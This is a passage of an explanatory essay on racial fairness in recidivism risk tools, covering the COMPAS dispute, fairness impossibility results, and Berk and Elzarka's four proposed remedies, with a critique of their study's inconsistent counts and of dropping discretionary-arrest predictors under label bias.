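# Four remedies for racial unfairness in recidivism risk tools

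## How recidivism risk tools work and what makes critics call them unfair

A recidivism risk tool is a statistical procedure that uses facts about a person, such as age and the number of earlier arrests, to forecast whether police will arrest that person again. Judges and parole boards across the United States consult these forecasts when they decide whom to release. Critics have long objected that the tools treat Black defendants unfairly, because arrest records reflect how police work as well as who commits crimes. To answer this objection, Berk and Elzarka (2019), in *Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment*, proposed four changes to how developers build and run the tools. Richard Berk, a criminologist and statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, and Ayya Elzarka, of Google, took no position on how far police bias distorts the records, but wanted a tool that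 critics might accept. Whether any of the changes can work depends on how a tool makes its forecasts and what exactly critics object to.

### Building a tool

Developers start with records of past defendants. Each record contains predictors (the facts the tool uses, such as age, current charges and priors, meaning earlier arrests or convictions) and an outcome, usually whether the person was arrested again within a set period after release. A statistical method then weights the predictors so that the forecasts match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible in one set of cases, the training data. Developers check the forecasts on a separate set they held back, the test data, because a model can fit chance patterns in its training data and seem more accurate than it is.

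In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the research and found that most recidivism risk tools in use appear to rest on older statistical methods. They could identify only one working example of advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. The Public Safety Assessment, a tool for decisions before trial, scores people on nine factors. Its weights seem to come from logistic regression, a standard way to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no event, with the results rounded to whole numbers for easy scoring.

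The forecasts are also not very accurate. Given two released defendants, only one of whom was arrested again, random guessing would give the rearrested defendant the higher score 50% of the time. In studies that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, six pretrial tools did so between 64% and 73% of the time.

A tool outputs a probability or a score, and somebody has to choose the cut-off above which a person counts as high risk. Lowering the cut-off catches more people who would reoffend but also flags more who would not. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, show that if the aim is to do the most good on balance, a judge should detain a defendant when the risk exceeds the harm of detention divided by the benefit of preventing a crime. Data cannot supply that ratio, which depends on how people weigh the two. Someone who thinks preventing a crime does twice as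 much good as detaining a person does harm, for example, should set the cut-off at 50%.

The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Risk Assessment Landscape* lists tools used in pretrial, prison, parole and probation decisions. Some states also allow risk scores in sentencing. Brookings' *Understanding risk assessment instruments in criminal justice* explains that the Public Safety Assessment, used at bail hearings, gives separate scores for a new crime, a new violent crime and failure to appear in court. Rules then convert the scores into recommended release conditions, which the judge may ignore. In December 2025, a statewide study for New Mexico's courts validated the tool (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, 2025). Judges often override the recommendations, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial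 and sentencing decisions.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a court releases 100 defendants, a tool sorts them into high and low risk, and two years later someone checks the arrest records. The results fit in a small grid called a confusion table.

| | Flagged high risk | Flagged low risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| No new arrest | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

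Several quantities come straight out of it:

- The base rate, the share of the group that has the outcome, is 40/100, or 40%.
- The share flagged as high risk is 50/100, or 50%.
- The false positive rate is the share of people with no new arrest whom the tool flagged anyway: 20/60, or 33%.
- The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool passed as low risk: 10/40, or 25%.
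- Prediction error is the share of forecasts of a given outcome that turn out wrong. For high-risk forecasts it is 20/50, or 40%, and for low-risk forecasts 10/50, or 20%.

The false positive and false negative rates measure errors among people with the same outcome (the rows), while prediction error measures errors among people with the same forecast (the columns). A judge at a hearing knows the forecast but not the outcome, so Berk and Elzarka regard prediction error as the figure that matters for policy. A defendant who would not reoffend has good reason to care more about the false positive rate.

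### The COMPAS dispute

That difference of viewpoint led to the best-known dispute about risk tools. COMPAS, a commercial product of Northpointe (now Equivant), scores defendants from 1 to 10. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and matched them to later arrest records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats every score above 4 as higher risk and counts a new arrest within two years as recidivism. Its counts give the following rates.

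| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged as higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Prediction error, higher-risk forecasts | 37% | 41% |
| Prediction error, low-risk forecasts | 35% | 29% |

ProPublica emphasized the false positive rates. Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to carry a higher-risk label. Northpointe replied that a higher-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups, which the table also shows. Other researchers defended the tool as calibrated, meaning that people given the same score have the predicted outcome equally often, whatever their group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, confirmed that COMPAS was approximately calibrated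 by race. It was not calibrated by sex. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that fewer than half of the women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. ProPublica responded to Northpointe that the company was taking the perspective of its customers, mainly judges, and that things looked very different to defendants wrongly classified as future criminals.

### Why both sides could be right

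Both sets of figures were correct, and the disagreement between them was unavoidable. Among the 100 people in the confusion table (Group A), 60% of those flagged high risk and 20% of those flagged low risk have a new arrest. Group B also has 100 people, but its base rate is 30%. For the same percentages to hold in Group B, the tool must flag 25 people as high risk, of whom 15 have a new arrest and 10 do not, and 75 as low risk, of whom 15 have a new arrest and 60 do not.

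Group B's false positive rate is therefore 10/70, or 14%, compared with 33% in Group A. Its false negative rate is 15/30, or 50%, compared with 25%. Nobody has treated the groups differently, but more people in Group A score above the cut-off, and in both groups 40% of the people above it are never arrested again.

Chouldechova puts the relation into one line. Write p for the base rate, e for the prediction error of high-risk forecasts, FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the false negative rate. Then

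FPR = p/(1 − p) × e/(1 − e) × (1 − FNR).

For Group A, this gives 0.4/0.6 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.75 = 0.33, as in the table. If two groups have the same e, above zero, but different p, they cannot have both the same FPR and the same FNR.

A tool can also have the same false positive and false negative rates for two groups while a given forecast is wrong more often for one group than for the other. In *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017) imagine 1,000 women on parole, half of whom fail, and a tool that misjudges 40% of those who fail and 40% of those who succeed. Its forecasts of failure and its forecasts of success are each wrong 40% of the time. They then double the number of failures, change nothing else, and call the new group men. The false positive and false negative rates stay at 40%, but forecasts of failure are now wrong only 25% of the time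 and forecasts of success 57% of the time.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove a general result about three fairness conditions in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. The conditions are calibration in each group, the same average score in both groups among people who go on to have the outcome, and the same average score in both groups among people who do not. All three can hold together only if the forecasts are perfect or the groups have equal base rates. Scores can come close to meeting all three only if one of those situations nearly holds. The proof does not depend on how anyone arrives at the scores, so replacing the tool with a human judge would not avoid the conflict.

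An unequal false positive rate is therefore weak evidence on its own that something is wrong with a tool, and calibration is weak evidence that the tool is sound. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of a bank that scores loan applicants by neighbourhood alone and ignores their incomes. Its scores can be calibrated by race and still shut out creditworthy Black applicants. All the figures so far also rest on the assumption that arrest records accurately show who reoffended. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that if re-arrest is a biased measure, accuracy measured against it is a poor guide to what is lost by making a tool fairer.

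### Three different complaints

Critics who call a tool biased may mean that its predictors are distorted, that the outcome it predicts is distorted, or that it accurately reflects an unjust world. Each problem needs a different remedy.

Arrest records, which these tools use as predictors, can make Black defendants look riskier than their conduct warrants. Suppose a Black man and a White man have sold drugs equally often, but police have arrested the Black man more. A tool that counts prior arrests will rate him the greater risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel consider this fault fairly easy to repair if the outcome the tool predicts is measured accurately, because a model that takes account of race can learn to give such arrests less weight for Black defendants. Berk and Elzarka doubt that longer records must show police hostility, since emergency calls largely determine where police go in big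 cities, and residents of disadvantaged neighbourhoods call more often. They may well be right about motive, but heavier policing can lengthen a defendant's record whatever the reason for it.

A distorted outcome is harder to deal with. Label bias is systematic error that arises when the recorded outcome (arrest) differs from the outcome of interest (crime). *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) cites a Seattle study in which concentrating police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for White people doing the same. Brookings gives the example of marijuana, which Black and White Americans use at roughly equal rates. Courts have convicted Black Americans of possession more often, so a tool that forecasts those convictions would rate them as riskier. The usual check would not reveal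 the error, because the test data contain the same skew as the training data.

Developers often respond by forecasting only arrests for violent crime, where the racial mix of people arrested roughly matches the racial mix of offenders that victims report. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) accepts that match but warns that it does not show re-arrest to be a reliable proxy for re-offending.

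The remaining complaint would apply even if the data were perfect. One group may really offend more often, for reasons that are themselves unjust, such as poverty, discrimination or exposure to violence in childhood. In the Broward County data, 21% of Black defendants and 12% of White defendants had a new arrest for a violent offence. Corbett-Davies and Goel think this suggests a real difference that past discrimination helped to produce, and that it is misleading to call a tool unfair for recording it. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reject the premise because reliable data exist only on who gets arrested, not on who commits crimes. The victims' reports make a real difference plausible for violent crime, though they don't show how large it is. The estimates of marijuana use are evidence against a real difference for drug offences. Where the difference is real, correcting the records will not remove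 it, so anyone who wants more equal forecasts must deliberately depart from the best estimate of risk.

### The four remedies

Berk and Elzarka's proposals each act at a different stage:

- Leaving out predictors that depend heavily on police discretion, such as earlier arrests for loitering, changes the choice of predictors.
- Training the model only on the most privileged group, in their case White defendants, and then applying it to everyone changes the choice of training cases.
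- Discounting the priors of less privileged groups leaves the trained model alone and changes the values fed in at forecast time.
- Making certain re-arrests, such as those for violent crime, count for less when the model is fitted changes the weights on outcomes.

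## The study that proposed the four remedies

Berk and Elzarka tried their four changes on the records of 300,000 people who came before a magistrate in one large American city between 2007 and June 2015. They began with an ordinary tool trained on everyone and reported almost identical results for Black and White defendants, though the counts in the study's own tables give some reason to doubt this. If the results were that similar, this tool never had the problem the remedies were meant to solve.

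### A tool that enough people would accept

Since a tool can rarely satisfy every definition of fairness, researchers tend to pick one or two and build a tool that meets them, which usually makes it less accurate. Berk and Elzarka thought that this didn't solve the political problem, since people with a different and equally legitimate view of fairness have no reason to give it up. Courts continue to decide thousands of cases while the disagreement remains unresolved.

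They therefore aimed for a "politically acceptable" tool, meaning one that enough stakeholders agree to go ahead with. Who counts as a stakeholder, and how many are enough, depends on the place. A city council, a commission or an advisory board might decide, and some people might still object afterwards. The definition does not require the tool to be objectively fair.

Berk and Elzarka had met determined opposition. They reproduce a poster for a rally against a risk tool. They say the tool had justified lighter supervision for low-risk people on probation, who were disproportionately Black. Officials had dropped zip codes from the predictors nearly a decade earlier because they worried about even the appearance of unfairness. They explained this at several public meetings, apparently to little effect.

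The study does not name its city, but it is probably Philadelphia. Berk and Elzarka cite the *Philadelphia Inquirer* for the city's number of homicides, and the local news site Billy Penn reported that Philadelphia's leaders were working with Berk on a pretrial tool. Some opponents there objected to any tool at all. In JustLeadershipUSA's *About Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (2018), campaigners who wanted to halve the city's jail population demanded that it use no such tool. Koepke's *Amicus brief on risk assessment instruments in Pennsylvania* describes a brief that urged the state's Supreme Court not to order one for Philadelphia, arguing that the tools learn from racial disparities and reinforce them. Better error rates are unlikely to win over people who oppose every tool. Berk and Elzarka recognized this, but hoped to find a middle ground with everyone else.

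The researchers adjusted their methods to answer the charges of bias "regardless of whether such claims are true". They accept that some police officers unfairly target Black people, but leave open whether this happens often enough to shift the arrest statistics, and think each city would have to examine its own records to find out. The study can therefore show whether a remedy makes the forecasts for the two groups more alike, but not whether it makes them more correct, because that would require an estimate of how far the arrest records are off.

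### The people and the predictors

All the cases in *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Optimal Transport* (Berk, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2021) come from arraignments, hearings that should take place within 48 hours of an arrest. An official reads out the charges, and a magistrate decides whether to release the person, sometimes on bail, or hold them until a later court date. The study includes only people who were released, so the data don't show what those who were detained would have done if released.

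About 67% of the people were Black and 32% White. Berk and Elzarka sorted them by what happened after release.

| Outcome after release | Everyone | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arrest | 57% | 58% | 56% |
| Arrest for a non-violent crime | 33% | 35% | 32% |
| Arrest for a violent crime | 10% | 7% | 11% |

The groups differ most on violent re-arrest, where the Black rate is more than one and a half times the White rate. The violent category includes a few offences, such as possessing child pornography, that involve no assault but that some stakeholders wanted to count. The follow-up was probably 21 months, because *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets* (Berk and Kuchibhotla, 2020) gives that period for what appears to be the same set of arraignments.

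Berk and Elzarka treated the eight and a half years as one period because, in other work, they had found little change over time in how risk was structured. They had considered that laws and police practice may change over so long a period.

The model used 21 predictors. Ten were counts of the current charges, such as weapons or property charges, and eight were counts of priors for serious crimes. The others were age, age at the first adult charge and the number of earlier sentences. The counts of priors were very uneven. At least half the people had no priors for violence, but the average was above six and the highest count was 449. Officials said such extremes were genuine, though Berk and Elzarka suspected errors in some of the largest counts of property priors.

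The study used arrests instead of convictions because plea bargains settle roughly 90% of cases, and the offence a person pleads to often has little to do with what they did. Arrests also predicted further arrests better than convictions did, but heavy policing of the same people would produce the same pattern, so this only partly supports using them.

The authors left race, ethnicity, gender, education and marital status out of the model as a precaution, although all five were available. Without gender, the model will probably overrate the risk that women pose, as COMPAS did. Withholding race is only a partial safeguard, because age and criminal history can also differ by race.

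### Boosting and the cost ratio

Berk and Elzarka randomly split the data into halves for training and testing. They fitted the model with stochastic gradient boosting, which combines a very large number of crude forecasts into one.

Suppose 10% of the training cases have a violent re-arrest. The method might start by giving everyone a risk of 10%. That is 90 points too low for each person whom police did arrest for violence, and 10 points too high for everybody else. The method then fits a small decision tree to these errors. A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person's first adult charge came before the age of 18. If the risk was mostly too low for the people who answer yes, the tree raises their scores. The method recalculates the errors, fits another tree to whatever is left, and carries on in this way. In symbols, the score after step t is

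F_t(x) = F_{t−1}(x) + ρ_t × h_t(x),

where x stands for a person's predictors, h_t for the new tree and ρ_t for the size of the step. Each tree may be only slightly better than guessing, but as *Tree-based machine learning methods for predicting vehicle insurance claim size* explains, the sequence can add up to a strong forecast. "Stochastic" refers to a modification by the statistician Jerome Friedman, in which each tree uses only a random part of the training cases. According to *Statistical Machine-Learning Methods for Genomic Prediction Using the SKM Library*, this improved forecasts significantly.

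The model estimates a probability for each of three possible outcomes and forecasts the most probable one. Berk and Elzarka used only the forecast category, because boosting tends to push the probabilities towards 0 or 1, which makes them, in their words, "terrible estimates". The study therefore does not address calibration, which was central to the COMPAS dispute.

The forecasts also depend on the cost ratio, which compares the number of false alarms with the number of missed re-arrests. In the earlier example of a court that released 100 defendants, the tool wrongly flagged 20 people and wrongly passed 10. It made two false alarms for each missed re-arrest, so in effect it treated a missed re-arrest as twice as bad as a false alarm. Developers can change the ratio by giving some training cases more weight. If they don't set it, the tool will still have a cost ratio, but it may not be one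 that anyone would have chosen.

In this study the officials responsible for arraignments provisionally set the ratio at 1 to 1 for every pair of outcomes. Missing a violent re-arrest therefore counted as no worse than forecasting one that never happened, which many people would probably dispute. Berk and Kuchibhotla later used 8 to 1, which they thought was closer to many stakeholders' priorities. Their model, trained only on White defendants, forecast violence for 28% of White and 41% of Black defendants, compared with 9% and 16% for the White-trained model in the 2019 study. The two models differed in other ways, but the ratio probably explains most of the gap, so the number of people the tool labels as violent is largely a policy choice.

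At a ratio of exactly 1 to 1, a tool wrongly forecasts violence for as many people as it wrongly clears. These errors cancel in the totals, so the share of people it forecasts as violent equals the share who are re-arrested for violence. If the ratio holds within each group, two groups can have the same share of violent forecasts only if they have the same base rate of violent re-arrest.

### The pooled baseline

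Before trying to treat everyone as White, Berk and Elzarka trained one model on all groups together (a pooled model) and checked it separately on Black and White defendants. The percentages below come from the counts in their confusion tables.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People in the test data | 48,241 | 101,477 |
| Forecast: no arrest | 54.3% | 54.5% |
| Forecast: non-violent arrest | 33.6% | 33.5% |
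| Forecast: violent arrest | 12.1% | 12.0% |
| Prediction error, no-arrest forecasts | 32% | 31% |
| Prediction error, non-violent forecasts | 53% | 54% |
| Prediction error, violent forecasts | 79% | 77% |
| Violent re-arrests that the model missed | 75% | 73% |

The model forecast a violent re-arrest for 12% of each group, and its errors were also nearly equal between the groups. Berk and Elzarka concluded that there was "no manifest evidence of unfairness", at least with this method, these cost ratios and these measures. They also concluded that racial bias in risk tools is apparently not inevitable. They warned against reading too much into the exact figures, since small changes in a model's settings can move them by several percentage points. When they repeated the analysis with new settings and new random splits, they found some differences that favoured Black defendants and some that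 favoured White defendants, but none seemed large in practice.

Berk and Elzarka were less careful in reporting accuracy. Forecasting no arrest for everybody would be wrong 43% of the time, while the model's no-arrest forecasts were wrong only 32% of the time. They present this as cutting the error by about a quarter, but it compares an error rate for everyone with one for only the people the model rated safest. Across all three kinds of forecast, the model was wrong about 44% of the time, so it was no more accurate than the blanket guess. It was still more useful, because the blanket guess identifies nobody as dangerous. Of the people the model forecast as violent, 23% had a violent re-arrest, about twice the rate among everyone in the test data.

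### Counts that do not match

The row totals of the confusion tables give the base rates in the test data. In the pooled baseline, the violent row for White defendants contains 1,859 + 1,779 + 1,234 = 4,872 people, or 10.1% of the 48,241. For Black defendants it contains 10,574 of 101,477, or 10.4%. These rates differ from the 7% and 11% that Berk and Elzarka report for the full data.

| Share with a violent re-arrest | White defendants | Black defendants |
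|---|---|---|
| Full data, as reported | 7% | 11% |
| Test data, pooled model | 10.1% | 10.4% |
| Test data, white-trained model | 7.3% | 11.3% |

The tables for the white-trained model match the reported rates, as do Berk and Kuchibhotla's test data, with 7.5% and 11.3%. Only the baseline does not match.

Chance can hardly explain this, because a random split of 300,000 people would not be so uneven. If 32% of them were White and 7% of those had a violent re-arrest, there were about 6,700 such people. With 4,872 of them in the test half, fewer than 1,900 would remain for the training half, or about 4% of the White people in that half.

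The mismatch undermines the baseline as evidence. Berk and Elzarka suggest that the results were so even because the two groups' base rates were "sufficiently alike", perhaps because everyone in the data had just been arrested. That explanation fits the rows of the baseline tables, but not the rates they report for the same people, and they call the difference in violent re-arrests notable. Suppose the true rates were 7% for White defendants and 11% for Black defendants, and the model still forecast violence for 12% of each group with the same prediction errors. Some of the near-equality would then disappear. The model would miss about 63% of violent re-arrests among White defendants and 75% among Black defendants. It would also make roughly two false alarms for each missed violent re-arrest in the White group, but only about one in the Black group.

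It is unclear what went wrong, if anything did. In both baseline tables the three outcomes occur in almost the same proportions as in the full data (57%, 33% and 10%), as one would expect if people had somehow been placed in the two tables without regard to race. In that case, one could learn nothing about race from the equal forecasts. This is only a guess, and other mistakes could produce similar proportions. Berk and Elzarka's reruns with new splits somewhat support their result, but the two do not give the base rates for those runs.

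The counts come from the version dated December 31, 2019, and match those in Berk and Elzarka's October 2019 draft. The final article appeared in *Criminology & Public Policy* in 2020 with an almost unchanged abstract, but Berk and Elzarka may have corrected the tables.

### The order of the trials

Berk and Elzarka removed priors for minor offences and all juvenile arrests before fitting any model, so their pooled baseline already included the first remedy. They then trained a model on White defendants alone and added each of the other two remedies to it separately. They therefore did not test the four remedies one at a time against a common starting point.

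| Run | Minor and juvenile priors removed | Trained on | Black defendants' priors discounted | Violent re-arrests down-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled baseline | Yes | Everyone | No | No |
| White-trained model | Yes | White defendants | No | No |
| Discounted priors | Yes | White defendants | Yes | No |
| Down-weighted re-arrests | Yes | White defendants | No | Yes |

Every run left out the minor priors, so the study cannot show what removing them achieved. The effect of training only on White defendants is also hard to isolate, because the natural comparison is with the doubtful baseline. The test sets also differ. The white-trained tables contain 180,990 people, about 60% of the data, although Berk and Elzarka describe equal halves. The last two remedies, which no run combined, are easier to judge because each starts from the white-trained model, whose tables agree with the reported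 base rates.

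## Leaving out arrests that depend on police discretion

Police have wide discretion over whom to arrest for some offences. They can ignore loitering or drug possession, for example, or look for it only in some parts of a city. The first of the four remedies leaves arrests for such offences, called discretionary arrests, out of the tool's predictors. Developers can still train the tool on everyone and apply the same formula to every defendant.

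### What Berk and Elzarka dropped

Berk and Elzarka discarded all of the city's counts of priors for less serious crimes, because some people say that police discretion gives these counts an unjustified racial skew, which makes them easy to criticize. They also discarded every juvenile arrest, for similar reasons and in response to the claim that young people's crimes reflect poor self-control and bad decisions more than any lasting criminal tendency. They kept adult arrests that were likely to lead to major felony charges, which often involve violence and an identifiable victim. They applied the same exclusions to Black and White defendants.

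Eight counts of priors remained: murder, violence, domestic violence, sexual offences, firearms, weapons, property crime and a broad category of serious crimes. This division is partly sensible, because a robbery victim usually calls the police, and officers then have less choice about whether to act. But some of the remaining inputs are open to the same objection as those removed. Arrests for carrying a weapon often begin with an officer's decision to search someone. The current charges also remained, including drug distribution, the offence for which the Seattle study found unequal arrest rates.

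The most important predictor in the white-trained model was the person's age when first charged as an adult. If a minor charge can set that age, a discretionary arrest can still affect the forecast. The outcome being forecast also seems not to have changed. Any new arrest for a non-violent crime counted as a re-arrest, presumably including loitering, so the tool would still have been trained to forecast new loitering arrests even though it no longer used old ones as predictors.

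Berk and Elzarka did not include the discarded minor and juvenile priors in any run, although they had the data to measure the effect of excluding them. They could have trained one version with those priors and one without, then compared how many Black and White defendants each version forecast as violent. Comparing the two versions' accuracy would have been less informative, because accuracy could only be measured against the arrest records that critics distrust.

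### Omitting race and removing its correlates

Two better-known proposals select predictors by their connection with race. One omits race itself, as Berk and Elzarka also did. The other removes every predictor that correlates with race, or removes the correlation statistically.

Leaving out discretionary arrests is different from leaving out every predictor that correlates with race. Berk and Elzarka's rule keeps priors for murder, which may well correlate with race, because police have little choice about whether to pursue a murder. It would also remove a type of minor arrest that was equally common in both groups, which a rule based on correlation would keep. A developer who removed everything correlated with race would probably have few predictors left, because age and criminal history can both differ by race.

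Skeem and Lowenkamp (2020), in *Using algorithms to address trade‐offs inherent in predicting recidivism*, compared three strategies that deal with race directly, using a matched sample of 67,784 Black and White people under federal supervision. Officials had assessed everyone in the sample with the Post Conviction Risk Assessment. One strategy omitted race, another "blinded" the algorithm to the effects of race, and the third gave the algorithm access to race. The outcome was an arrest for a violent crime.

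The strategies made almost no difference to accuracy. The AUC, which is how often a person with the outcome scores higher than a person without it, was 0.71 or 0.72 in every case. The correlation between score and race ranged from 0.00 to 0.21. A correlation of zero, which one would expect from blinding, means that Black and White people have the same average score. Even at 0.21, race accounts for only about 4% of the variation in scores. Removing the whole average difference between the groups therefore lowered the AUC by at most about 0.01.

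The errors did depend on the strategy, with each strategy striking a different balance between equal false positive rates and equally reliable high-risk forecasts. Skeem and Lowenkamp concluded that giving a tool access to race can produce the best calibration and the least imbalance in errors, so leaving race out was not the fairest option by these measures.

*Should Algorithms that Predict Recidivism Have Access to Race?* gives an example of how access to race might help. Two defendants, one Black and one White, each have two convictions for drug possession and 6 points from the rest of their records. A score of 10 counts as high risk. Because police target Black people more for drug arrests, the tool adds one point per conviction for the Black defendant and two for the White defendant. They score 8 and 10, so only the White defendant counts as high risk. If the developers had left out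 drug possession, both would have scored 6. Leaving it out gives identical records the same score, but it also discards whatever the convictions reveal about the White defendant, whose convictions may be better evidence of risk than the Black defendant's.

Skeem and Lowenkamp checked all their forecasts against later arrests. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, a tool with access to race can build that difference into its forecasts and still look well calibrated. They counted only arrests for violent crimes, which makes this less of a worry, but their results are therefore weak evidence about tools that forecast arrests of every kind. They did not test removing discretionary arrests.

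### When an extra predictor makes forecasts worse

Statisticians often advise developers to give a model every predictor they have, since the model can learn to ignore the useless ones. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that this advice can fail under label bias, when the tool learns from arrests but the court cares about crime. According to their rule, developers should leave a predictor out if, among people who are alike on all the other predictors, it correlates with arrest in one direction and with crime in the other. In symbols, write Y for crime, Y′ for arrest, Z for the predictor in question and X for the rest. The condition is

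sign Cov(Y, Z | X) = −sign Cov(Y′, Z | X).

When it holds, the model without Z forecasts crime at least as well as the model with Z, by average squared error. The result requires the forecast to be linear in Z, which it always is when Z is a yes-or-no predictor.

A factor could be associated with more arrests but less crime. To show how, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues imagine two people with the same number of earlier arrests, only one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, and assume that where people live has little effect on how much crime they commit. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

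| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier arrests | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that an offence leads to arrest | 1 in 2 | 1 in 5 |
| Earlier offences implied by the record | 4 | 10 |
| Expected later offences | 5 | 8 |
| Expected later arrests | 2.5 | 1.6 |

It takes fewer offences to build up a given record where there are more police, so the person in the heavily policed area has probably offended less. The figures for later offences assume that the average person in either area commits 6, and that people tend to move halfway back towards that average. On these assumptions, the person in the heavily policed area can be expected to have more arrests but commit fewer offences. A tool that uses neighbourhood will correctly rate this person as more likely to be arrested, but a court that reads the score as a risk of crime will wrongly conclude that this person is more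 likely to offend. A tool that ignores neighbourhood will rate the two people equally, which is closer to their actual risks of offending.

This result depends on the move towards the average. If one person again committed 4 offences and the other 10, each could expect two more arrests, and knowing their neighbourhoods would not improve the forecast.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues confirmed the pattern by simulating people whose arrests depended on both their conduct and how heavily their neighbourhood was policed. One model predicted later arrests from earlier arrests alone, and another also used neighbourhood. The model that included neighbourhood was better at predicting arrests, but the model without it was better at predicting conduct when neighbourhood had only a weak effect on conduct.

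Leaving out loitering arrests can make a tool more accurate about crime even when they predict rearrest and crime in the same direction. Suppose that, among otherwise similar people, those with a loitering arrest are 10 percentage points more likely to be arrested again but only 3 points more likely to commit a crime. A tool that uses loitering arrests will rate these people 10 points riskier than the others, overstating the difference in crime by 7 points, while a tool that ignores the arrests will rate both groups the same, understating it by only 3. Ignoring them is therefore better in this case. If the true difference in crime were 6 points, using them would be better, because the tool would overstate the difference by 4 points instead of understating it by 6.

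Write a for the difference in arrests and c for the difference in crime. Adding the predictor then changes the average squared error in proportion to

(a − c)² − c² = a × (a − 2c).

When a is positive, the predictor does harm whenever c is less than half of a, not only when c is negative and the signs are opposite. In the simulation, with the settings that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues chose, their equations give opposite signs only while the coefficient linking neighbourhood to conduct is below about 0.09, but the smaller model has the lower squared error until that coefficient reaches about 0.38.

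Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also prove that if arrest records differ from crime only by random noise unrelated to the predictors, a and c are equal and adding a predictor can only help. Leaving out a predictor can therefore improve the forecasts only if the errors in the records are systematic.

The researchers next used 25,918 real cases of Black and White people arrested for felonies in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. One model used age and the number of earlier arrests. The other also used whether the latest arrest took place in a heavily policed district. The records contained later arrests but not later crimes, so the researchers simulated the crimes. They gave each person a probability of offending that depended on age, earlier arrests and a term for the district, and they varied the district term.

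The smaller model did better when people from heavily policed districts were less likely to offend than similar people from elsewhere. The larger model did better once they were sufficiently more likely to offend. The test combines real arrests with hypothetical crimes, so it shows how the right choice of model depends on what one assumes about crime, but not which assumption is true.

### Whether the rule covers minor arrests

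In these examples the developers drop neighbourhood and keep every earlier arrest. Berk and Elzarka used no location predictors and instead dropped some of the earlier arrests. The theorem applies to any predictor, but its condition is harder to defend for a minor arrest than for a neighbourhood, because an arrest usually reflects something the person did as well as how closely police were watching.

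If two people have the same serious priors but one also has five arrests for loitering, those arrests might mainly reflect heavy policing where that person lives. In that case, as with the two neighbourhoods, the serious priors probably overstate how much the person has offended, and a model trained on arrests will wrongly treat the loitering arrests as a further sign of danger. But the loitering arrests might instead reflect a disorderly life that goes with more crime of other kinds. They would then correlate with arrest and with crime in the same direction, and the theorem would give no reason to drop them. Dropping them could still be right if the difference in crime is less than half the difference in arrests.

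Nobody can calculate that difference from arrest records, since it depends on crimes that police never recorded, but there is some indirect evidence. Besides the Seattle study of drug dealing, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite research that used mobile phone movements to measure how often drivers sped. The number of speeding tickets still varied between neighbourhoods after the researchers accounted for actual speeding. Together with the figures on marijuana use, this suggests that policing explains a good part of who gets caught for drug and traffic offences. This evidence does not show whether someone with a drug arrest is more likely to commit a robbery later.

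The case for excluding these arrests therefore depends on what the tool forecasts. A minor prior is probably a strong predictor of another minor arrest, partly because the person still encounters the same police, so a tool that forecasts arrests of every kind has good reason to leave it out. The case is weaker for a tool that forecasts only violence. It is weakest for juvenile arrests, because Berk and Elzarka dropped all of them, even those over which police have little discretion, such as an arrest for a shooting by a 16-year-old. Berk and Elzarka also report that people who start early are generally higher risk. Age at first adult charge may recover part of that information, but only for people whom prosecutors charged as adults.

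Zanger-Tishler and colleagues came closest to a real test in medicine, where they could check the forecasts against the outcome of interest. Health systems use forecasts of medical costs to choose patients for extra care, although they are trying to identify medical need. White patients have better access to treatment, so they tend to have higher costs than equally sick patients from minority groups. The researchers trained one model on 150 predictors and another on only 128 of them, which left out past costs and demographic facts. They then counted how many of the patients chosen by each model had at least three chronic diseases the following year. The smaller model found more of these patients however many places the programme had, and it also chose more Black patients.

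Past costs resemble past arrests more closely than a neighbourhood does, because in both cases the same skewed process produces the predictor and the outcome in the training data. The result is encouraging for the remedy. However, the smaller model still had detailed information about each patient's current health. A court has no comparable record of what a defendant has done, so a tool that loses its minor priors has less other information to predict from. The researchers removed the demographic facts at the same time, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing past costs.

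Jabri, who examined a commonly used recidivism tool, suggests a more practical way to choose which predictors to exclude. Some predictors add only a little accuracy while widening the difference in scores between groups. A developer can measure both effects without knowing anything about unrecorded crime, and drop the predictors that widen the difference most relative to the accuracy they add. This doesn't establish whether the wider difference is an error.

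### Modelling the gap between arrest and crime

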